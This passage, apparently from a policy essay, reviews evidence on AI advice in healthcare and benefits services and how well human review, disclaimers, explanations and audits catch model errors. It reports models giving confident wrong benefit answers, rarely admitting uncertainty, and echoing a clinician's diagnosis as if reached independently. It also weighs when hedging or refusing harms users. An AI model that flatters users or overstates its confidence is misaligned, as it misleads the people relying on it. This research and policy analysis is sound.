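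The study measured ChatGPT's advice, not what patients did with it. Someone who can hardly breathe may go to hospital whatever ChatGPT recommends. The advice is more dangerous for someone who feels only slightly unwell and hopes to be told they can wait.

### Questions about public services

Wrong advice about benefits does harm more slowly and is harder to notice. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, tested models on more than 22,000 questions people might ask about government services, such as how to apply for Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes. It compared the answers with official government sources.

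Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* names five of the models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Many answers were correct, but quality varied widely, especially on specialised or less common questions. The models tried to answer every question and rarely admitted that they didn't know something. Their long replies often buried the important facts.

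Llama wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. This error could put a parent through an expensive and unnecessary procedure. Gpt-oss-20b gave wrong advice about Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people who bring up a child whose parents have died, telling users they couldn't get it if they received other benefits for the child.

A grandmother who believes that answer won't apply, so no official makes a decision and she has no refusal to appeal. The agency has no record of her either. A wrong answer to a potential claimant can therefore be harder to detect than a wrong answer to an official.

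All five models are small, cheap or old, so the results don't show how the best models of late 2026 would perform. The results are still relevant because public bodies also care about price. The ODI found that smaller models often gave comparable results at lower cost, and advised against rushing into large, expensive ones. Computer Weekly reports no overall error rate, so its article is better evidence of how the models fail than of how often they fail.

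The UK government announced partnerships with Meta and Anthropic in January 2026 to develop assistants for public services. Such an assistant could look up the official rules instead of relying on what the model learned in training, which should prevent some errors. But it would also carry the government's authority, so users would have even less reason to doubt it.

### When caution does harm

Making models hedge and refuse more often, the obvious remedy, can be worse than an imperfect answer for people with no other source of help. The man with the beta blocker may be asking on a Saturday night because he can't reach his doctor. If ChatGPT only tells him to see a doctor, he has to decide alone with no new information.

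Whether a model should answer or refer users elsewhere depends partly on what other help they have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask about a drug, and 300 of them would make a dangerous choice without help. If a model gives dangerous advice to 5 percent and everyone follows its advice, 50 people make a dangerous choice, 250 fewer than if it had refused to answer. But if all 1,000 could call a pharmacist who is wrong 1 percent of the time, only 10 would make a dangerous choice, so the model would do better to refer them to the pharmacist.

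The benefit of answering is probably smaller than the first comparison suggests, because a model that is right when tested alone may still not help a frightened person who leaves out the most important symptom. A wrong answer might also lead someone not to seek available help.

Both companies accept part of this argument. OpenAI prefers a hedged right answer to no answer, and Anthropic treats unhelpfulness as a real drawback, not a safe default. Hedging can also be specific. The man can learn what to ask about from "I'm sure you shouldn't stop suddenly, but I don't know whether your dose is too high," but not from "I may make mistakes."

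The best answer therefore depends on what other help the person has, which a model can find out with a quick question such as "Can you reach a pharmacist tonight?" If they can, the model should refer them to the pharmacist and tell them what to ask. If they can't, it should tell them what is safest until morning and which symptoms mean they should call an ambulance.

The argument against caution is much weaker for the benefits official, who can check the answer herself. If the model shows her which two payments decide the case and declines to give a verdict until she has checked them, the check takes her a few minutes and might prevent the claimant from losing his income by mistake.

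## Does human review catch the model's errors?

Developers and lawmakers rely on human review to stop a model's mistakes before they harm anyone. How well this works depends on how many cases people review and how many of the errors they correct.

Suppose an agency decides *N* cases and the model gets a share *e* of them wrong. Staff review a share *c* of the cases and catch a share *d* of the errors in them. The number of errors left is then:

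*N* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

In an invented example, a model that is wrong 2 percent of the time makes 200 errors in 10,000 benefits claims. If staff review every claim and catch 40 percent of the errors, 120 remain. If experts check only 0.3 percent of the claims, the rate Open Rights Group reported for the Home Office's asylum summaries, about 199 errors remain even if the experts catch every error in the claims they check.

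An agency can raise *c* to 100 percent by telling staff to look at everything. Raising *d* is much harder.

### Why better models may get less scrutiny

A reviewer in this invented agency sees 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one. If a proper check takes ten minutes and catches 40 percent of errors, she spends about 21 hours checking for each error she catches. If the model were wrong only 0.2 percent of the time, she would spend more than 200 hours. She or her manager may well decide that her time is better spent on other work.

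Older research on automation also suggests that people will check less. In a discussion of aviation, *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have. The article also describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Their ability to read the heart tracing themselves may explain why they didn't accept it in the rest.

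Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, argue that accurate models can be more dangerous in one respect, because people trust them and their remaining errors are harder to spot. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The main experiments with planted errors can't settle the question either, because 30 to 50 percent of the advice in them was wrong, far more than a reviewer would normally see.

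A better model may do less harm even if people check it less. Suppose the invented agency's model improves from 2 percent errors to 1.5 percent and the staff stop checking altogether. The number of uncaught errors rises from 120 to 150. If the model instead improves to 0.5 percent, only 50 errors remain, even with no review. OpenAI's 2023 forecast that people will check less as models improve is therefore most worrying when a small improvement makes a big impression.

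### Seeing the model's answer first

Reviewers usually see the model's recommendation before forming their own view. They then tend to start from it and look for reasons to accept it, which psychologists call anchoring.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent. If an agency first tries a model on its easiest cases, its staff might develop the same misplaced trust in the model.

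Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, show how a wrong recommendation can distort the evidence people later use to judge it. They asked 105 people who said they were doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The doctors believed an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The doctors saw each outcome immediately.

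The doctors gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56 percent of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, because fewer of the others got the drug. A doctor who just counted recoveries would think the AI had been right. She could discover the mistake only by comparing patients who had received the same treatment. When Vinas and colleagues asked the doctors to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, the average rating was 69.5 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct answer was 50 for both.

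The same could happen in a benefits office. If a model marks some claims as doubtful and an official checks those files more closely, she will find more faults in them even if the model chose the claims at random.

Vinas and colleagues then asked 118 doctors to judge a drug that did nothing, with 70 percent of patients recovering whether or not they took it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients the AI had labeled "highly sensitive" and 47.2 for the others, when the correct answer for both was zero. But the disease was invented, so the doctors had no medical knowledge to check the AI's labels against. The researchers concede that the doctors probably assumed someone had already validated the system, and that deferring to it may have been reasonable.

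One remedy is for reviewers to write down their own view before they see the model's. A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Doctors diagnosed better under either arrangement than with conventional resources, so it isn't clear that the order affects average accuracy much, though it may matter more when the model is wrong.

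Reviewers can also influence the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model may adopt a clinician's diagnosis and present it as though it had reached it independently. An official who types "I think he's over the limit, do you agree?" may therefore get back a better-worded version of her own opinion.

### Trials with deliberate mistakes

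*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised trial to test whether doctors with AI training notice a chatbot's errors. The 44 doctors, recruited in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained errors that the researchers had planted and meant to be subtle but identifiable. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

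*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given a set containing errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given the flawed set also had the correct top diagnosis less often, by 18.3 points.

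The scores include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice, so the gap in the other three was probably wider. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may be help that the doctors missed rather than harm from the wrong advice. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did compare decisions with and without AI advice. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct advice made the professionals much more likely to decide correctly.

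Showing reviewers how accurate a model's advice is likely to be can help them catch its errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ratings of how accurate each recommendation was likely to be. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true effect could be small or quite large. The ratings came from three other AI models, so they gave the doctors more AI advice but no new evidence about the patient.

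Doctors in ordinary practice may be less suggestible than these results imply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the trial doesn't show how many of its errors they caught.

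Judges don't seem to follow AI advice blindly. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who hadn't seen the recommendations. Judges in other courts also frequently overrode the tools, and one study found that the tools' influence declined over time.

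These tools mostly use simple statistical formulas to produce a risk score. A language model can give a judge three persuasive paragraphs, which may be harder to dismiss. Still, the judges' resistance is good evidence that people don't always defer to a computer.

### When reviewers make things worse

The formula at the start assumes that reviewers never replace a right answer with a wrong one. If they wrongly overturn a share *h* of the correct recommendations they see, they add this many errors:

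*N* × (1 − *e*) × *c* × *h*

The invented model gets 9,800 of its 10,000 claims right. If reviewers catch 40 percent of its 200 errors, they correct 80 claims. But if they also wrongly overturn 1 percent of the correct recommendations, they add 98 errors, and the agency ends up with 218 errors instead of 200. To reduce the total, they have to wrongly overturn fewer than about 0.8 percent of the correct recommendations. That limit falls as the model gets more accurate.

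In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions alone. They then showed the doctors the answers and sources given by an AI system called CORA and let them change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. Seeing CORA's output led the doctors to correct far more mistakes than it caused.

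But the published counts also imply that CORA alone would have been right 87.5 percent of the time. The doctors' 736 final answers divide as follows:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA made 92 errors, and the doctors gave the right answer in 31 of those cases, or about 34 percent. They also gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. In 61 of these 67, the doctor had started out wrong and stayed wrong despite seeing the right answer. Letting the doctors decide increased the number of errors from 92 to 128.

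The doctors did better with the AI's advice than without it, but their final answers were worse than the AI's own. This counts against human review only if the alternative is the model alone. The experiment also gave the doctors little chance to contribute anything CORA lacked, whereas in a clinic they could examine the patient's skin and ask what had changed.

Other trials found a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, those with access to a language model scored 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74 percent. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

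Wu and colleagues gave 101 American doctors difficult cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Doctors who could use GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than those who couldn't, but their plans scored below those the leading models wrote alone. The doctors often left out the AI's good recommendations. Adding all of them would have raised the doctors' scores above the AI's, because doctors and AI made different mistakes. Human review could therefore improve on a good model's plans, although it didn't in this study.

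The trial also suggests that omissions will be the hardest errors for reviewers to catch. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems alone, more than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A reviewer can notice a wrong dose on the page, but she has to work through the case herself to notice a missing test or an arrest left out of a summary.

Benefits staff may also gain more from accepting advice than from resisting it. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49 percent of difficult benefits questions correctly. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40 percent on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. Telling these caseworkers to distrust the chatbot could have cost some of their clients money.

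Sometimes the human is more accurate than the machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one analysis which found that the tool in the randomised court trial was unnecessarily harsh and misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own. They also review a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm because they used relevant facts it didn't have, such as aggravating circumstances. Others made worse decisions because they relied on facts that mattered little. For example, they were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misbehaviour before trial.

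### When review should be required

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors blame someone else. He proposed that an agency first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan before the agency adopts it.

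The newer trials support much of Green's claim: trained doctors with good reason to look carefully still missed many errors. But the claim can be taken too far, since the doctors in the CORA experiment caught a third of the model's errors and the judges often resisted their tool. Human review that catches a third of errors is worth having if it adds few new ones, but it doesn't make an unreliable model safe.

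His demand for evidence is therefore the most useful part of the proposal. Before an agency requires review, it should compare the model alone, its staff alone and the two together on the same realistic cases. If staff with the model make more errors than the model alone, reviewing every case will probably hurt the people it is meant to protect. If the model does badly alone, the agency shouldn't use it in the hope that reviewers will catch its errors.

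Staff may catch more errors if they review only the decisions where mistakes do the most damage, such as refusals. Suppose the invented model recommends refusing 3,000 of the 10,000 claims, and 150 of its 200 errors are wrong refusals. Staff who review only those 3,000 claims have more than three times as long for each one. If the extra time raises their detection rate from 40 to 60 percent, they catch 90 errors, compared with 80 when they reviewed everything. They also can't turn a correct approval into a refusal, because they never see the approvals. Anthropic's exemption for some wholly favourable decisions makes sense for this reason, although an agency would have to test whether the extra time helps.

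Some reasons to require human review have nothing to do with accuracy. A claimant may want someone to hear his explanation, and the law may reserve the judgement for an official who can answer for it. These are good reasons to involve a reviewer even if she rarely improves the decision, but the agency shouldn't then present her signature as proof that someone has checked the facts.

### What makes review more than a signature

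Anthropic requires a qualified person to review high-risk output "meaningfully". In practice, the reviewer needs competence, time, independent evidence and the authority to overrule the model. The organisation also needs to measure how often the reviewer overrules the model and how many errors the reviewer catches. Experiments support some of these conditions better than others.

The evidence is strongest that competence helps reviewers catch a model's errors. When the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists got the answer right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still went wrong more than half the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI output. A course on AI is not enough either. The doctors in the Pakistan trial had taken one and still did badly, though the trial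 can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

None of the trials above tested how much more reviewers catch when they have more time. The same article reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, which suggests that time matters. An official with four seconds per file can't open the payslips, but nobody has established whether ten minutes would be much better than five.

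The case for *independent evidence* is strong but indirect. In the CORA experiment, doctors who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the sources. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer who reads only what the model has selected can become more confident in the model's mistake.

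The model's explanations cannot replace evidence. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not undo the damage from biased AI recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors given biased answers also did no better after seeing the model's reasoning, although the estimates were very imprecise. Reviewers need the original transcript, payslip or scan. They also have to use it well, and the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments failed to do so even though they could see the recovery rates.

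The trials can't show how much reviewers' authority matters, because the participants' final answers always counted. The cancelled humanities grants show why reviewers need it, since DOGE staff overruled the acting chairman when he objected. In the formula, *d* should therefore count only the errors that reviewers get corrected, which makes it zero for a reviewer who spots every mistake but can't change any of them.

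No trial above tested whether measuring reviewers' performance improves it, but an agency can't know whether its review works without measuring it. To interpret an override rate, the agency also needs to know the model's error rate. If staff overrule 0.2 percent of recommendations and a separate audit shows that 2 percent are wrong, staff catch at most a tenth of the errors.

An agency can measure how often reviewers catch the model's errors by planting files with known errors among the real ones, much as the researchers did, and making sure that none leads to a real decision. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is probably between 28 and 54 percent. The planted files have to be rare, or reviewers will become more alert than usual. If one file in every hundred is planted, the agency would need 5,000 reviews to include 50 planted files, so a small office might wait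 years for a result.

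## Which disclosures and design measures change what people do?

Disclosure is cheaper than human review, but people use the word for different kinds of message. A *general disclaimer* tells users that the model can make mistakes. An *uncertainty statement* tells them how doubtful a particular answer is. A *notice* tells people that an organisation used AI in a decision about them.

Suppose the benefits official's assistant has counted a claimant's back pay in the wrong month. A general disclaimer might remind her to open the payslips, but it looks the same on every file, so it gives her no particular reason to check this one. An uncertainty statement could draw her attention to this file if the model reports lower confidence when it is wrong. A notice to the claimant lets him use what he knows about the back pay to contest the refusal, but it doesn't make her check anything.

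To test a disclosure or design measure, researchers have to find out how often people accept wrong advice and how often they accept right advice. A measure can easily get people to accept wrong advice less often by making them suspicious of all advice. It helps them tell good advice from bad only if the gap between the two rates widens.

### General disclaimers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a fixed reminder to verify an AI model's advice. In the study, 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. About a quarter of them saw the reminder after every piece of advice.

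On the logic questions, people who disagreed with wrong advice switched to it 44 percent of the time with the reminder and 56 percent without it. They switched to right advice 71 percent of the time with the reminder and 66 percent without it, although that increase could be chance. Overall, the reminder made people significantly better at telling good advice from bad on these questions, but it had no such effect when they estimated what was in the jars.

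A one-sentence reminder can therefore help, at least briefly. But each participant saw only four pieces of advice in about ten minutes, while an official may see the same reminder on hundreds of files. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that keeps appearing.

Chatbots now rarely include such warnings in their medical answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found disclaimers in 26.3 percent of answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97 percent in 2025. The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but GPT-4 still included disclaimers in 16.5 percent of its answers. Only 2.5 percent of answers about medication safety and drug interactions had them. These figures cover only the answers, and an app may still display a permanent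 notice beside them. If people stop noticing fixed warnings anyway, the decline matters less than it seems to.

### How sure is this answer?

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine hedged in the first person, as in the paper's title, people had less confidence in it. Later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that hedging reduces overreliance.

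The wording of an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 52 percent relied on one that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent on one that began "I am certain it's". Even when the answer began "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, 68 percent relied on it.

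Such strong effects are dangerous if the model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, each with a percentage for how certain the system was. The researchers balanced the claims so that high certainty was no more common for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Participants still used 63 percent of the high-certainty verdicts and only 47 percent of the low-certainty ones.

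Bo and colleagues tried a more detailed version, highlighting the words where GPT-4o's uncertainty was highest. On the logic questions, this cut acceptance of wrong advice from 56 to 38 percent. Acceptance of right advice also fell, from 66 to 52 percent, though that drop could be chance. With the highlighting, people also gained more confidence when they had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice. A model's uncertainty about a word can be high merely because another word would fit equally well, so the highlighted words may have nothing to do with the doubtful fact.

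An uncertainty statement would help the official more if it named the doubtful fact, for instance, "I can't tell which month the second payment belongs to." She would then know which document to open. But the model can write this only if it detects the problem. If it misreads the payslip without detecting the error, the answer won't include a warning, and an official who is used to seeing warnings may assume the answer is reliable.

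### Explanations and links to evidence

Two experiments with language models suggest that explanations mostly make people accept more answers, even though they give people reasoning to check for mistakes.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They prepared right and wrong answers with GPT-4o and varied whether each came with an explanation, links to sources or both. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked participants to judge the model DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation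 but usually couldn't solve the problem.

| Experiment | What people saw | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 78% | 67% |
| | Answer and explanation | 83% | 78% |
| | Answer and sources | 68% | 73% |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 77% | 80% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 54% | 60% |
| | Explanation in favour of the answer | 58% | 74% |
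| | Model's full reasoning | 54% | 75% |
| | Arguments for and against the answer | 47% | 68% |

In the first experiment, the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw no explanation accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Explanations increased acceptance of both and reduced interest in asking follow-up questions. Among people who saw a wrong answer, 65 percent of those given no explanation or sources said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 28 percent of those given an explanation.

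Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be convincing without showing how the model reached its answer. Explanations can still make people more accurate overall. The acceptance rates in the table imply that if the model in the first experiment had been wrong only 2 percent of the time, people would have been right in 77 percent of cases with an explanation and 66 percent without one. With explanations, they would have accepted far more right answers and caught slightly fewer wrong ones. A company could therefore truthfully report that explanations make its customers' staff more accurate, even though a claimant whose file the model misread would be worse off.

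Links to sources worked better, leading people to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. People opened a link in only 22 to 28 percent of cases, but the improvement probably came from those who clicked, because the mere presence of links made all answers, including wrong ones, seem more credible. In addition, 45 participants wrote that they had departed from the model's answer when the sources contradicted it. The sources were also unusually good. The researchers found that all were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate. A link to an irrelevant page might make an answer more credible without giving the reader a way to find the mistake.

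People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For instance, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Developers could use software to flag such contradictions for the user, though this would miss wrong answers whose explanations are consistent.

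Presenting arguments on both sides is promising, but each group in Palod and colleagues' experiment had only 25 people. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement amounts to roughly seven answers and could easily be chance. A model also wrote the counterarguments, so people can use them to decide what to check, but not as a substitute for checking.

Warren and colleagues made evidence easier to reach by letting participants open two documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 people opened none. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent of the time when it was wrong, a far wider gap than any in the table.

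The experiment doesn't prove that the documents caused the gap, because every group had them. Participants could also choose to "do more research" without any downside, whereas an official who does that falls behind on her files. In early trials, people focused on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit.

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict, but it did affect how much they read. Eighty-three percent of people without a real explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those with one. For a benefits office, this suggests putting the payslip on the official's screen, and perhaps showing her the model's explanation only after she has read the payslip.

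### Deciding before seeing the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or an enforced pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it.

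The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation chose the same wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time. With a forcing function, this fell to 48 percent.

People still did better without the AI in those cases. They found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time on their own, 27 percent with a forcing function and 8 percent when they saw the suggestion immediately. Forcing functions didn't change overall accuracy across the meals. A rough calculation from the published averages therefore implies that people were slightly less accurate with them when the AI was right, at 67 percent instead of 72.

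The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment is better evidence for forcing people to think than for any particular way of doing it. But people liked and trusted the designs less when they worked better. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much friction can reduce performance. Officials who find a step annoying will look for a way around it, such as typing "refuse" into the first box on every file.

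The 2021 experiment didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show whether people resist fluent advice in the same way. Bo and colleagues' experiment partly answers this. All participants made their own decision before seeing any advice, and those who saw GPT-4o's ordinary advice still switched to it in more than half of the cases where it was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so we don't know how much worse that group would have done.

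In another version, the advice gave an argument but left out the final answer, so people had to work it out. On the logic questions, they accepted wrong advice 37 percent of the time instead of 56, and right advice 58 percent of the time instead of 66. With the jars, they spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took to make their first estimate, and more often ignored advice that would have helped. This broadly agrees with the 2021 result that friction makes people accept wrong advice less often but also pass up some good advice.

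None of the language models in these experiments is among the best of late 2026. Explanations made wrong answers more persuasive with two different models and two kinds of question, so the effect probably isn't specific to GPT-4o. The evidence that a fixed reminder helps is much weaker, since the benefit appeared in only one of two tasks in a single experiment.

### Telling the affected person

A notice can help when everyone inside an organisation has missed the same mistake. For example, the scholars who lost their humanities grants could have disputed ChatGPT's labels if they had known about them.

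A sentence stating that AI was involved gives the claimant a reason to ask questions. To show him what to correct and how, the letter also has to include the two payments that put him over the limit, a contact and a deadline. California's new employment law partly meets this need by letting a dismissed worker request a description of the data about her that the system used.

Notice gives more work to the person with the least time and money, and many wrong decisions will still go unchallenged, so agencies shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as proof that their decisions are right. An official might check more carefully if she knows the claimant will see her reasons, but the experiments above didn't test this.

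### Logs, audits and incident reports

The evidence for organisational measures is different, because most of what has been described so far comes from cases that lacked them. Those cases show what the measures might have revealed, but not whether having them makes people check more carefully.

A *log* records the model version, the prompt, the documents given to the model, its answer, the official's decision and the reason for any override. If an agency discovers that its model misreads back pay, it can use the log to find other claims with the same problem. The Department of Veterans Affairs couldn't do this with clinical notes because it had no way to identify those that AI had helped to write. But a log is also another store of sensitive medical and financial data, and if managers judge staff by their override rates, staff may start overriding the model to meet a target.

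A *random audit* covers decisions that nobody has complained about. An auditor takes a random sample of finished cases and decides them again without seeing the model's answer. If 1.2 percent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 250 will contain three errors on average and has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. The Home Office's pilot uncovered faulty asylum summaries, which is some evidence that such checks work.

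Incident reports are cheaper but cover only errors that somebody has noticed. They work better for invented legal citations, which are easy to prove, than for omissions such as an arrest left out of an asylum summary. They can therefore show that several offices have the same problem, but not how common it is. Reporting systems also need a category for AI, which the Department of Veterans Affairs' patient-safety system lacked.

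Developers could also publish error rates for specific uses, such as disability claims with irregular earnings. This is a proposal, and it would require a lot of testing. If a model makes no mistakes on *n* test cases, we can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is under 1 percent, a developer would therefore need the model to handle about 300 such claims without an error, and would have to repeat the test for each new version. Publishing a low rate could even encourage deference, because an official would feel reassured but still not know which answers were wrong.

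### A benefits office that combines these measures

Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a year and its model recommends refusing 3,000 of them. Deciding a claim without AI takes 40 minutes. All figures in this example are invented.

The office wants officials to form their own judgement on the recommended refusals, where mistakes do the most harm. If officials received only those files, they would know the recommendation before opening them, so the office mixes in 3,000 recommended approvals, chosen at random. For each file, the official records her decision and the fact it depends on before she sees the model's recommendation. If she disagrees with a recommended approval, the approval stands unless a colleague agrees with her.

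The man with the back pay is among the people the model recommends refusing. The official opens his payslips, finds two months over the limit and records that he doesn't qualify. Her decision matches the model's recommendation. Because she decided first, the model didn't influence her, but she made the same mistake on her own, and the match makes the refusal look more certain than it is.

Her screen now shows the payslips the model cited, but she has already misread them, so seeing them can't correct the mistake. The screen also lists every document the model did not cite, including a letter from his employer. If she opens the letter, she'll learn that one payment was back pay and approve the claim.

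Suppose she is behind on her work and doesn't open it. The audit has only a 1 in 40 chance of including his claim. The audit could still help him if it finds the same mistake in someone else's claim, because the office could then search its log for other refusals that involved back pay.

Meanwhile, he receives a letter telling him that AI recommended the refusal. It lists the two payments that counted against him and whom to call. He recognises the back pay at once. If he calls, the office can correct the decision before he falls behind on his rent.

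| Measure | Failure it addresses | What it can miss | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent first judgement | The model's answer influences the official | Mistakes that both make | 1,500 hours (15 minutes for each of 6,000 files) |
| Cited evidence and a list of uncited documents | The official doesn't see the document that matters | Documents missing from the file, or that she doesn't open | 200 hours (2 minutes a file), plus software |
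| Random audit with a log | Repeated mistakes that nobody reports | Rare mistakes and most individual cases | 167 hours (40 minutes for each of 250 claims), plus storage |
| Notice to the claimant | Mistakes that the whole office has missed | People who can't respond or have no reason to | 150 hours (30 minutes for each of 300 replies), plus postage |

Together, these measures take about 2,000 hours a year, compared with about 6,700 hours to decide every claim without AI. The first judgement takes three quarters of the 2,000 hours, so a manager will probably try to cut it first. Mixing in only 1,000 approvals instead of 3,000 would save 500 hours. But three out of four files the official sees would then be recommended refusals, and she would soon learn to guess the model's answer before opening them.
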